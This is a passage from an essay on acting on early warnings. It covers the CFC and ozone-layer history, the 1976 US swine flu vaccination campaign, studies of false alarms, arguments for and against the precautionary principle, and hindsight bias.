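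Walters thought that the NIH committee, which met in public and published its records, was a good model for other new fields, such as transplanting animal organs into people. Berg was more doubtful that the conference itself could be a model. He wrote that it had worked because the issue was new and the scientists doing the research had raised the alarm themselves and settled on a plan before a permanent opposition could form. They were also willing to compromise because they wanted the research to continue. He expected a similar meeting on embryonic stem cells or modified crops to end in acrimony, because people disagreed about values and many had money at stake. The 300 people who gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 had much more varied backgrounds, and they did not try to agree on a single statement.

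The NIH's main means of control, the threat of losing grants, has also weakened. In the 1970s federal agencies funded most recombinant DNA research, so a scientist who broke the rules risked losing that money. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after he tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients in 1980. The threat doesn't work on companies that fund their own experiments, and by 1995, according to figures Walters cites, American industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on health research, compared with the federal government's $13.4 billion.

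## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to today: action before proof of harm

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Three years later the United States moved to ban CFCs as spray-can propellants, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit production worldwide. By comparison, American regulators had taken 51 years to act on the first official warning about leaded petrol.

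### A chemical with no known faults

Early refrigerants burned, corroded metal or poisoned people, sometimes fatally. In 1929 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind leaded petrol, recommended replacing them with two CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12. They did not burn, had very low toxicity and reacted with almost nothing. DuPont began making CFC-12 the next year. By 1968 customers were buying 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. About 30,000 tonnes of the two gases escaped into the air between 1930 and 1948, and about 500,000 tonnes escaped in 1970 alone.

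Joe Farman, who wrote the European Environment Agency's history of CFCs and the ozone layer and played a large part in the events, thinks a conventional risk assessment in 1965 would have found no grounds for concern. The assessors might have noted that nobody knew what became of CFCs in the atmosphere, but they would have added that 30 years of use had done no apparent harm. Laboratory experiments published in 1907 and 1934 had shown that chlorine helps to break down ozone. Farman expects the assessors would have dismissed this too, because there was at least 10,000 times more ozone than CFC at the relevant heights.

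### How a stable gas destroys ozone

In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported finding CFCs all over the world, in amounts that implied nearly all of the gas ever released was still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would eventually go and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

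1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere cannot break them up. Nothing near the ground removes them quickly.
2. Air currents slowly carry them up into the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. Molina and Rowland calculated that an average molecule would last between 40 and 150 years.
3. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, strong ultraviolet light splits the molecule and frees a chlorine atom.
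4. The chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃). The resulting molecule then meets a loose oxygen atom and lets the chlorine go:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is unchanged and can repeat the process, so a small amount of CFC could destroy a large amount of ozone. Sometimes the chlorine takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, but a further reaction can release the chlorine. The destruction ends permanently only when the chlorine drifts back down to the lower atmosphere.

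The long delay between CFC emissions and their full effect on ozone was the best argument for acting early. In 1974 the atmosphere held only about five years' worth of CFC production. Molina and Rowland calculated that at constant emissions the concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times that level. Any measured loss of ozone would probably keep getting worse for some time even after emissions fell. They also pointed out that their calculation covered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on particles in the stratosphere.

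### Spray cans first

Americans had already argued about the ozone layer in the early 1970s, when scientists feared that exhaust from planned fleets of supersonic airliners would damage it. That debate made it easier to campaign against CFCs. In 1977 the United States issued rules against using them as propellants in spray cans, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar action. Nobody had yet detected any loss of ozone. Congress amended the Clean Air Act that year to let regulators act on "a reasonable expectation" of harm without conclusive proof.

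The industry wanted to wait. In June 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". It then denied until 1986 that such evidence existed. But Farman acknowledges that manufacturers also gave a lot of money to outside scientists working on the problem.

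Western Europe did much less. In 1980 the European Community froze its capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12 and told member states to cut their use in spray cans by at least 30 per cent from 1976 levels. Farman calls the freeze little more than a token gesture, because most European plants were running well below capacity. Makers of plastic foam soon used the CFCs that the spray-can industry no longer bought.

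Meanwhile, the forecasts kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued at about their current rate. Its estimate was about 7 per cent in 1976 and about 16 per cent in 1979, then 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Chemists were remeasuring the speeds of many linked reactions, and correcting one of them could change the estimate greatly.

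Scientists practiced foresight properly here, publishing numerical estimates and revising them as the evidence came in. But the revisions could only improve how the models represented reactions they already included. In 1984 the official estimate of ozone loss was the lowest so far, although severe losses had already begun over Antarctica.

### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from its station at Halley for decades, purely out of scientific interest. Jonathan Shanklin joined in 1977 after answering an advertisement for a physicist who could program. One of his main tasks was checking and correcting the station's readings, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

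Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. A normal reading of 300 means all the ozone overhead, brought down to ground level, would form a layer three millimetres thick. October readings at Halley had been falling for years, and in 1983 they went below 200 for the first time. Farman, Shanklin and their colleague Brian Gardiner published the record in *Nature* in May 1985 and blamed chlorine for the decline.

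The result surprised scientists, who had expected to see the first losses about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the expected change in the global total as about 1 per cent a decade.

Some scientists doubted that chlorine was responsible. Some thought that unusual winds were bringing up air with little ozone in it, and others suspected the solar cycle. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on clouds enabled chlorine to destroy the ozone. In winter, strong winds circle Antarctica and trap air that gets cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride and other compounds that are harmless to ozone react and give off chlorine in a form that weak sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys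 ozone very quickly. Research aircraft flew into the ozone hole in 1987 and found strong evidence for this explanation.

Molina and Rowland had pointed out this gap in 1974. They knew that particles might matter, but no one had imagined what particles would do over Antarctica.

### What NASA did with its suspect readings

A NASA satellite had been passing over Antarctica since 1978. In *What did NASA know?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) corrects the popular story that its software threw out the low ozone readings as errors and that nobody at NASA noticed until the British paper led them to recheck the data. He admits that he had told this story too.

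The software marked readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them. It calculated ozone levels by comparing the satellite's measurements with a set of standard profiles, the lowest of which contained 200 units. The method was not reliable for values far below that.

Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data at NASA, write that slow computers had left the team about nine months behind. The team processed the October 1983 readings in June 1984 (Schmidt says August) and spotted the cluster of suspect values within hours. After ruling out a fault in the satellite, they looked for a ground measurement to compare. The American station at the South Pole had reported about 300 units, roughly double the satellite's figure. That reading was wrong because someone had used the wrong channels on the instrument, but the station's scientists did not withdraw it until 1986. Halley's readings would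 have shown which figure was right, but the British did not send them to the international data centre that NASA relied on.

The South Pole's readings for October 1984 matched the satellite's. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference held in Prague the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman remembered things differently. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's article, he said the software was flagging about 70 per cent of the October data and no one was looking at it. The December 1984 summary is good evidence that people were looking at it, as is Farman's own chapter for the European Environment Agency, where he wrote that NASA scientists were already re-examining the flagged readings.

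The groups had an earlier chance to compare their data. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia asking whether satellites could confirm his low values. A manager there replied that he had forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the team in Maryland that ran the ozone instruments. Had the letter arrived, the team could not have answered at once, because it had not yet processed the data, but it would have known whom to ask in June 1984. Japanese scientists also reported low ozone from their Antarctic station in 1984, but few people paid attention. Schmidt blames poor communication between groups more than trust in software, and the dates support his explanation.

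### A treaty that members could tighten

Governments had been negotiating since 1981. The United States, which had already restricted CFCs in spray cans, wanted limits on particular uses, while the Europeans, who had plenty of spare production capacity, wanted a cap on capacity. In March 1985 the governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them only to research, monitoring and sharing information, with controls to follow if justified.

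The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed on 16 September 1987, began modestly. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and to 50 per cent from 1998. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its target by importing CFCs instead of making them. Developing countries got ten more years to comply.

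The protocol also required panels of experts to reassess the science and the available technology at least every four years, after which members would decide whether to change the controls. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of world consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The decision would bind all members, though by 2001 they had never needed such a vote.

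The treaty's members quickly used the reviews to strengthen it. In London in 1990 they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. The original cuts would have been far too small. Farman uses the combined amount of chlorine and bromine in the air in the late 1970s as a threshold for significant damage. Neither the 1987 terms nor the London and Copenhagen changes guaranteed that the atmosphere would ever return to that level. It took members until 1995 to agree on a schedule that would achieve this.

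The fund mattered because China and India had become the largest CFC producers. In 1999 it approved $150 million to close China's CFC production over ten years and $82 million to close India's. The fund is still operating. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to add $695 million.

The choice of substitutes went less well. Manufacturers preferred to replace CFCs with two related families of chemicals: HCFCs, which also damage ozone, though much less, and HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Farman calls this approach "deeply flawed". Surveys had shown that careless working practices were releasing large amounts of CFCs, so the world needed much less replacement gas than the amount of CFCs it had been using. He would have pushed harder for equipment that needed none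 of these chemicals. Instead, the fund spent most of its money on replacing CFCs with HCFCs, and then had to find more money to replace the HCFCs.

In 2016, members agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the phase-down will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

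### Recovery, and a world without the treaty

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. In their 2022 assessment, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

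The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades by mass of missing ozone, the measure WMO (2026) uses, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, and could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

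That comparison leaves out everything the treaty prevented before 2000. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled a world in which nobody had regulated these chemicals and production had grown by 3 per cent a year. That world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer across the northern middle latitudes. These results depend heavily on the assumption of steady growth, and people would probably have cut back as the damage mounted. But CFCs last so long that much of that damage would have been unavoidable by then.

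The ozone layer's recovery could still be delayed. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these leaks and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade. WMO has also warned that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). This is worrying because routine measurements, taken for no practical purpose, revealed what the models had missed.

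### Why the industry stopped resisting

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later described the Montreal Protocol as precaution. Farman thought the negotiators had simply been "overtaken by events", by which he meant the ozone hole. Bhartia and McPeters write that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though it did a lot to make the public and politicians accept the cuts that followed.

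By September 1987 the hole had been public knowledge for two years, but the results from the research aircraft were not yet out. These dates suggest that governments were acting on damage they could see and a cause they could not yet prove. The American spray-can rules of 1977 are a much clearer case of precaution, but they covered only one use of CFCs in one country. Forecasts of a 2 to 4 per cent loss would very likely not have persuaded anyone to halve production.

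Even so, the 1974 warning greatly helped the search for the cause of the ozone hole. Because of the decade of work that followed it, Farman's team could name a likely cause in the same 1985 paper that announced the hole, and other scientists already had the instruments and the chemistry to test the idea.

Fear of skin cancer gave ordinary people a personal reason to care, but European governments did little in the 1970s even though Europeans could get skin cancer too. It was mostly luck that Americans had just been through the argument over supersonic aircraft while European environmental groups were busy with acid rain.

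The structure of the industry made agreement much easier. Some 13 groups of companies made about 75 per cent of the world's CFCs. Farman writes that they were content to close old plants if they had time to profit from the replacements. The treaty therefore offered them a new market in exchange for the old one, an offer few industries facing regulation get. This explains how the phase-out could go so fast, but not why the companies wanted a deal in the first place. DuPont was already the largest producer in 1975, when it was resisting controls. It did not tell its customers that it accepted some limits until September 1986, after the ozone hole had appeared and critics had reminded it of its newspaper promise.

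Robert Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol, in a field where the industry paid for nearly all the research. CFC makers also funded research, but public bodies such as NASA and the British Antarctic Survey had their own instruments and published their findings. The two cases probably turned out differently more because of this independent research than because of anyone's character.

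The review clause also helped, because it let the parties tighten the rules with each new finding without negotiating a new treaty. Of these histories, it comes closest to the corrigible decision that Collingridge recommended. But Farman thought it led negotiators to keep settling for too little, because they expected agreement to be easier at the next meeting. Although they could correct the rules every few years, CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century, so some of what escaped while they waited will still be there in 2100.

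## The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign and the record of false alarms

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population against a new strain of influenza. His government acted within weeks of the first warning, far faster than American regulators had acted against leaded petrol or CFCs. But the pandemic never came, and the vaccine seems to have paralysed a few hundred people. The campaign is one of the best documented false alarms, largely because the next health secretary commissioned a study of it, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), from a scholar of the presidency and a physician.

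### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Several of the sick men had Victoria, the ordinary flu strain of that winter. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine flu virus in four others, including the man who died. Scientists believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

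The virus was clearly passing from person to person. Only 13 men were known to have fallen ill, but blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. Large outbreaks in 1946–47, 1957 and 1968 had also led many specialists to think that pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years, and the virus had appeared close to when the next one was due. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected of these specialists, had just explained this theory in the *New York Times* and warned of "an imminent natural disaster".

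The theory rested on three dates, and one of them was wrong. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC laboratory that identified the 1976 virus, explains in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that scientists had misclassified the 1947 virus, which was only a variant of the existing strain. Without 1947, the pandemics since 1890 had come at intervals of 28, 39 and 11 years, which show no pattern.

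By early March the Army, state health officials and the World Health Organization (WHO) had looked for swine flu elsewhere and found no other outbreak. Even at Fort Dix, Victoria had become the dominant strain.

### How a possibility became a certainty

The CDC's committee of outside vaccine advisers met on 10 March. For the first time, scientists had found a new strain early enough to make a vaccine before the next flu season. Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting.

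Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. He asked at what point to stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered.

David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that described "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioned the 1918 death toll. Two days later, after meeting Sencer, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Within five days, and without any new evidence, the official assessment had changed from an unlikely and probably mild pandemic to a certain catastrophe.

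On 24 March Ford brought leading scientists to the White House and asked for a show of hands. Everyone supported the programme. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to wait in his office for anyone who wanted to raise doubts privately. Ford was sincere, but many of the scientists thought he had already decided, and one later regretted staying silent. Alexander was not there because the officials who drew up the guest list had not proposed him. Congress voted $135 million within three weeks.

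In April a WHO meeting advised countries that could make the vaccine to consider storing it while they watched for further cases. In *WHO Knows Best?*, the historian Dehner (2010) traces this advice to a practical limit, since hardly any country besides the United States could have made enough vaccine for its population. The advice may therefore not show the humility that the Americans lacked. D. A. Henderson, an American public health official, wrote in 1979 that the decision might look sound in retrospect but was "borne of necessity". Dehner argues that if a pandemic had come, waiting would have repeated the failures of 1957 and 1968, when vaccine reached most people too late.

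### Forty million vaccinations

The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them against lawsuits. Congress agreed in August, during a scare about a fatal illness among war veterans who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. The illness turned out to be something new, later called Legionnaires' disease.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a vaccination. His explanation was good, but it would have been more convincing before the deaths.

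In November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. More cases followed, and a survey of neurologists suggested that the syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. In January they estimated that vaccination raised the risk of the syndrome about elevenfold, to one case in 105,000 people, with one death for every two million vaccinated. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

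That autumn, doctors found only one case of swine flu in the country that they could not trace directly to pigs. The programme cost federal, state and local agencies more than $120 million. People who blamed the vaccine for their illnesses filed over 4,100 lawsuits, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

### No point at which to reconsider

Neustadt and Fineberg found overconfidence "in theories spun from meagre evidence" and experts determined to make politicians do the right thing. They rejected the common suspicion that Ford had acted to win votes. But they faulted officials for committing too early to more than they had to decide, and for not preparing to reconsider.

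Sencer's memorandum combined two decisions: whether to produce the vaccine and whether to give it to everyone. Manufacturers needed an answer on production within about two weeks, because the vaccine is grown in fertilised eggs and egg supplies had to be arranged. The decision to vaccinate everyone could have waited for months. Because Sencer set one deadline for both, his superiors had only about two weeks to consider the largest vaccination campaign in American history.

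Officials reviewed the programme in June, July and December. But *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the study, argues that the first two reviews had nothing to check the programme against. Nobody had written down its assumptions, such as that one dose would protect a child or that the states could finish in three months. Nor had anyone said what evidence would change the plan. As long as advisers told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability "unknown", he had no reason to reconsider.

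Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine but waited to begin mass vaccination until a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted officials to ask experts for probabilities. Doctors disliked giving them because they thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a guess, but two experts who give different numbers have to explain why they differ.

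The officials used their imagination on only one outcome, a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Mathews sent colleagues a new history of that pandemic and gave Ford a copy. The officials gave much less thought to the most likely outcome, which was no pandemic and a series of alarming side effects.

Their incentives also favoured vaccination. Even a humble official would face far more blame for doing too little than for doing too much. One official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews thought no politician could tell voters afterwards that a risk of 2 or 5 per cent had seemed too small to act on.

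Thirty years later, Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), saying that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. If the virus had spread, they argue, the benefits of the vaccine would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. Sencer's staff also had a serious objection to storing the vaccine. The vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, whereas flu made people ill within days and could cross the country by air. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks began.

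This is a good defence of the decision to make the vaccine and a fair defence of the March plan to use it. It is a weaker defence of the decision to begin vaccinating in October, after eight months without a second outbreak. Sencer and Millar themselves call that decision "worthy of serious question and debate".

### When precaution is worth its cost

Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist on the expert committee, explained its reasoning with a table of four outcomes: a pandemic with or without a vaccination programme, and no pandemic with or without one. He saw avoidable harm only in a pandemic without a programme. On that view, any chance of a pandemic justifies vaccinating everyone, because vaccination has no significant drawbacks.

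A better rule includes the cost. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. Precaution costs *C* whether or not the disaster happens, and it avoids part of the loss, *A*, if the disaster does happen. The expected loss is *pL* without precaution and *C* + *p*(*L* − *A*) with it. Precaution is therefore worthwhile when

*C* + *p*(*L* − *A*) < *pL*, which simplifies to *pA* > *C*.

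The rule is to act if the probability times the avoided loss (*A*) exceeds the cost of acting (*C*), or equivalently, if the probability is greater than *C*/*A*.

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that a swine flu epidemic could cost more than $6 billion, and that buying and giving the vaccine would cost $1 for each person in the target population. For 213 million Americans, *C* is $213 million. If the campaign would have prevented half of the $6 billion loss, *A* is $3 billion and the threshold is about 7 per cent.

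| Chance of an epidemic | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Worth acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $60 million | $213 million | No |
| 10% | $300 million | $213 million | Yes |
| 20% | $600 million | $213 million | Yes |

The experts' private estimates fell on both sides of this threshold. A member who put the chance at 2 per cent and one who put it at 20 per cent should have disagreed about the programme, at least on economic grounds, but they agreed because neither told the group their estimate.

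The value of a vaccination campaign depends partly on how many people accept the vaccine. Schoenbaum and his colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic and found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit. Vaccinating only adults aged 25 and over would bring a net benefit if more than 59 per cent accepted. The analysis appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccination began. By then a Gallup poll had found that 53 per cent of Americans intended to be vaccinated, but only about a fifth eventually were.

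The rule assumes a single decision that cannot wait. Alexander's question suggested making the vaccine but giving it only if the virus reappeared. With the same figures, and a 10 per cent chance that it would, this plan costs $107 million for the vaccine plus an expected $11 million for giving it, which is $96 million less than vaccinating everyone at once. But people who catch the flu before they are vaccinated lose the benefit. The expected benefit of immediate vaccination is $300 million, so waiting is better if the delay would lose less than about a third of it. The committee needed to debate on 10 March how much a delay would lose. Sencer's staff thought that it would lose most of the benefit, but some sceptical state officials said afterwards that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak.

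The same calculation works for lives. At one death per two million vaccinations, vaccinating all 213 million people would kill about 107. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. If the vaccine could prevent half that many deaths, vaccination would prevent more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of a similar pandemic was above 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. This leaves out people who were paralysed but survived, but it suggests that the side effect alone would not have made the March decision wrong. By December, with still no sign of a pandemic, stopping was much easier to justify.

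### The *Late lessons* reports

Whether officials should lean towards precaution in general depends partly on how often warnings turn out to be right. The largest collections of cases are the two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports by the European Environment Agency, published in 2001 and 2013. From the 14 case studies in the first volume, the Agency drew twelve lessons, which in brief are:

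1. Respond to ignorance as well as to risk and uncertainty.
2. Pay for long-term monitoring and for research into early warnings.
3. Look for blind spots and gaps in scientific knowledge.
4. Remove barriers to learning between disciplines.
5. Take account of how people use a technology in the real world.
6. Examine the claimed benefits as well as the risks.
7. Compare alternatives, and favour diverse and adaptable technologies.
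8. Use lay and local knowledge alongside that of specialists.
9. Consider the assumptions and values of different social groups.
10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties.
11. Remove institutional obstacles to learning and action.
12. Act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of analysing indefinitely.

Ford's officials followed the twelfth lesson and neglected the seventh, since they never seriously compared vaccinating everyone with storing the vaccine.

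The lessons are sensible, but the cases behind them are not a fair sample of warnings. The first volume's editors invited industry representatives to suggest examples of needless precautions and received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, they took advice on topics from scientists, including members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. They looked for authors who had already been deeply involved in the subjects. The resulting chapters were well informed, and some were written by people who had fought for the warnings they described.

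Choosing cases because they ended badly is a form of selection bias, like studying fire alarms only in buildings that burned down. Such a study could show how people ignored an alarm, but not how often alarms go off when there is no fire. According to the second volume, "irresponsible corporations" caused most of the harm in its historical chapters. That may be true of those chapters, but they cannot show how companies usually respond to a warning.

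### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The Agency tried to fill this gap in the second volume. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for claims of over-regulation and health scares, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false positives, mostly from a handful of books and lists by critics of regulation.

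They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it. Later evidence then had to show, with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67 per cent or more), that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They sorted the cases that failed this test into five groups:

| Group | Reason for rejecting the case | Example |
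|---|---|---|
| Real risks, about a third | Evidence shows a hazard | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out", about a third | Evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarms | No regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The activity poses other risks | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-offs | Reducing one risk would increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |

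After review, four cases still counted as false alarms. The first was the swine flu campaign. The second was a US decision in 1971 to plant extra maize because officials expected a crop disease, southern corn leaf blight, to devastate the harvest again. The disease returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. The third was the warning labels that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism did not seem to apply to people. The fourth was American regulators' long reluctance to approve food irradiation, which kills bacteria and which a WHO review found safe in 1981.

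Hansen and Tickner's review does not support their strong conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. Their figure of 4.5 per cent, or four out of 88, is the share of complaints about regulation that met their definition of a false positive. To find how often precaution is unnecessary, a researcher would need a list of precautionary measures chosen without regard to how they turned out. The list would also need to include warnings that nobody acted on if the researcher wanted to find how often warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner excluded those warnings, so their count leaves out the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which was plainly a false alarm.

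The definition also makes false positives hard to find. About a third of the cases remain undecided, and some of them may prove false alarms. Restrictions can keep a case undecided, because researchers have less reason to study a product that nobody uses. The swine flu campaign was unusual because it was clear after the next winter whether the alarm had been false.

Hansen and Tickner's categories also leave no room for an exaggerated warning, where the hazard is real but much smaller than people feared. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. An official US assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forests but harm to some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner therefore classed acid rain as a real risk. That corrects Wildavsky, but it doesn't show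 whether the damage was as great as people had feared.

The review did discredit the lists it examined. Critics of regulation had presented 88 cases as overreactions, and about a third involved real hazards.

### The case against precaution

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued more generally that societies become safer mainly by trying things, finding out what goes wrong and correcting it. In his view, regulators who demand proof of safety first prevent the trials that would produce this knowledge, and society loses the wealth that pays for hospitals and sound buildings. Where dangers are hard to predict, he preferred to rely on resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, rather than try to prevent each danger.

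The usual reply is that trial and error works only if errors show up quickly and people can undo them. Lead and CFCs met neither condition. A vaccine's side effects, by contrast, can appear within weeks, and in 1976 a good surveillance system detected them and the programme stopped.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle, one that forbids any step that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance, because both regulating and doing nothing carry risks. The principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The swine flu debate fits this description well. Ford's plan to vaccinate everyone and Alexander's wish to hold the vaccine back were both precautions, but only the danger Ford feared had a famous precedent.

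Sunstein's objection works against the strong principle, but few defenders of precaution would ban everything that carries a risk. Hansen and Tickner point to nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism but can form cancer-causing compounds. In 1978 American regulators lowered the permitted amount in bacon instead of banning nitrites, and required manufacturers to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the harmful reaction. Within a year nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing compounds.

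Officials also sometimes act too late. According to *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, independent reviews of the responses to SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2020 both identified waiting for "sufficient" evidence as a mistake. No general rule for or against precaution can settle when to act, because the right decision depends on probabilities and consequences that differ from case to case.

### What knowing the ending does to a case history

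In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment. In one, people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff gave some of them only the background and told others how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. He then asked everyone how likely each ending had been.

People who had read only the background gave the British about a one in three chance of winning. Those who had also read that the British won put the chance at more than half. People who read other supposed endings also rated those endings as more likely, and the ending they read changed which facts in the passage they thought mattered. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they still could not set it aside.

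With Ruth Beyth, he also asked students, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, to estimate the chances of various events. Later he asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, most remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

When a danger proved real, hindsight bias makes the early warning look obvious, and historians easily forget the other warnings that officials were hearing at the time. It also makes people who acted against a danger that never appeared look foolish. Alexander seems wise now because there was no pandemic. If there had been one, historians might have blamed his question for a delay that led to thousands of deaths.

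Even careful interviews are open to this problem. The committee members gave Neustadt and Fineberg their private estimates of 2 to 20 per cent after the pandemic had failed to appear, when a low number was more comfortable to remember. A better record comes from April and May 1976, before anyone knew the outcome, when Schoenbaum's team asked 15 scientists and epidemiologists for their estimates. According to Dowdle, they put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10 per cent. They also expected that any epidemic would look more like those of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918.

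## Mirror life, 2024–2026: restraint before the technology exists

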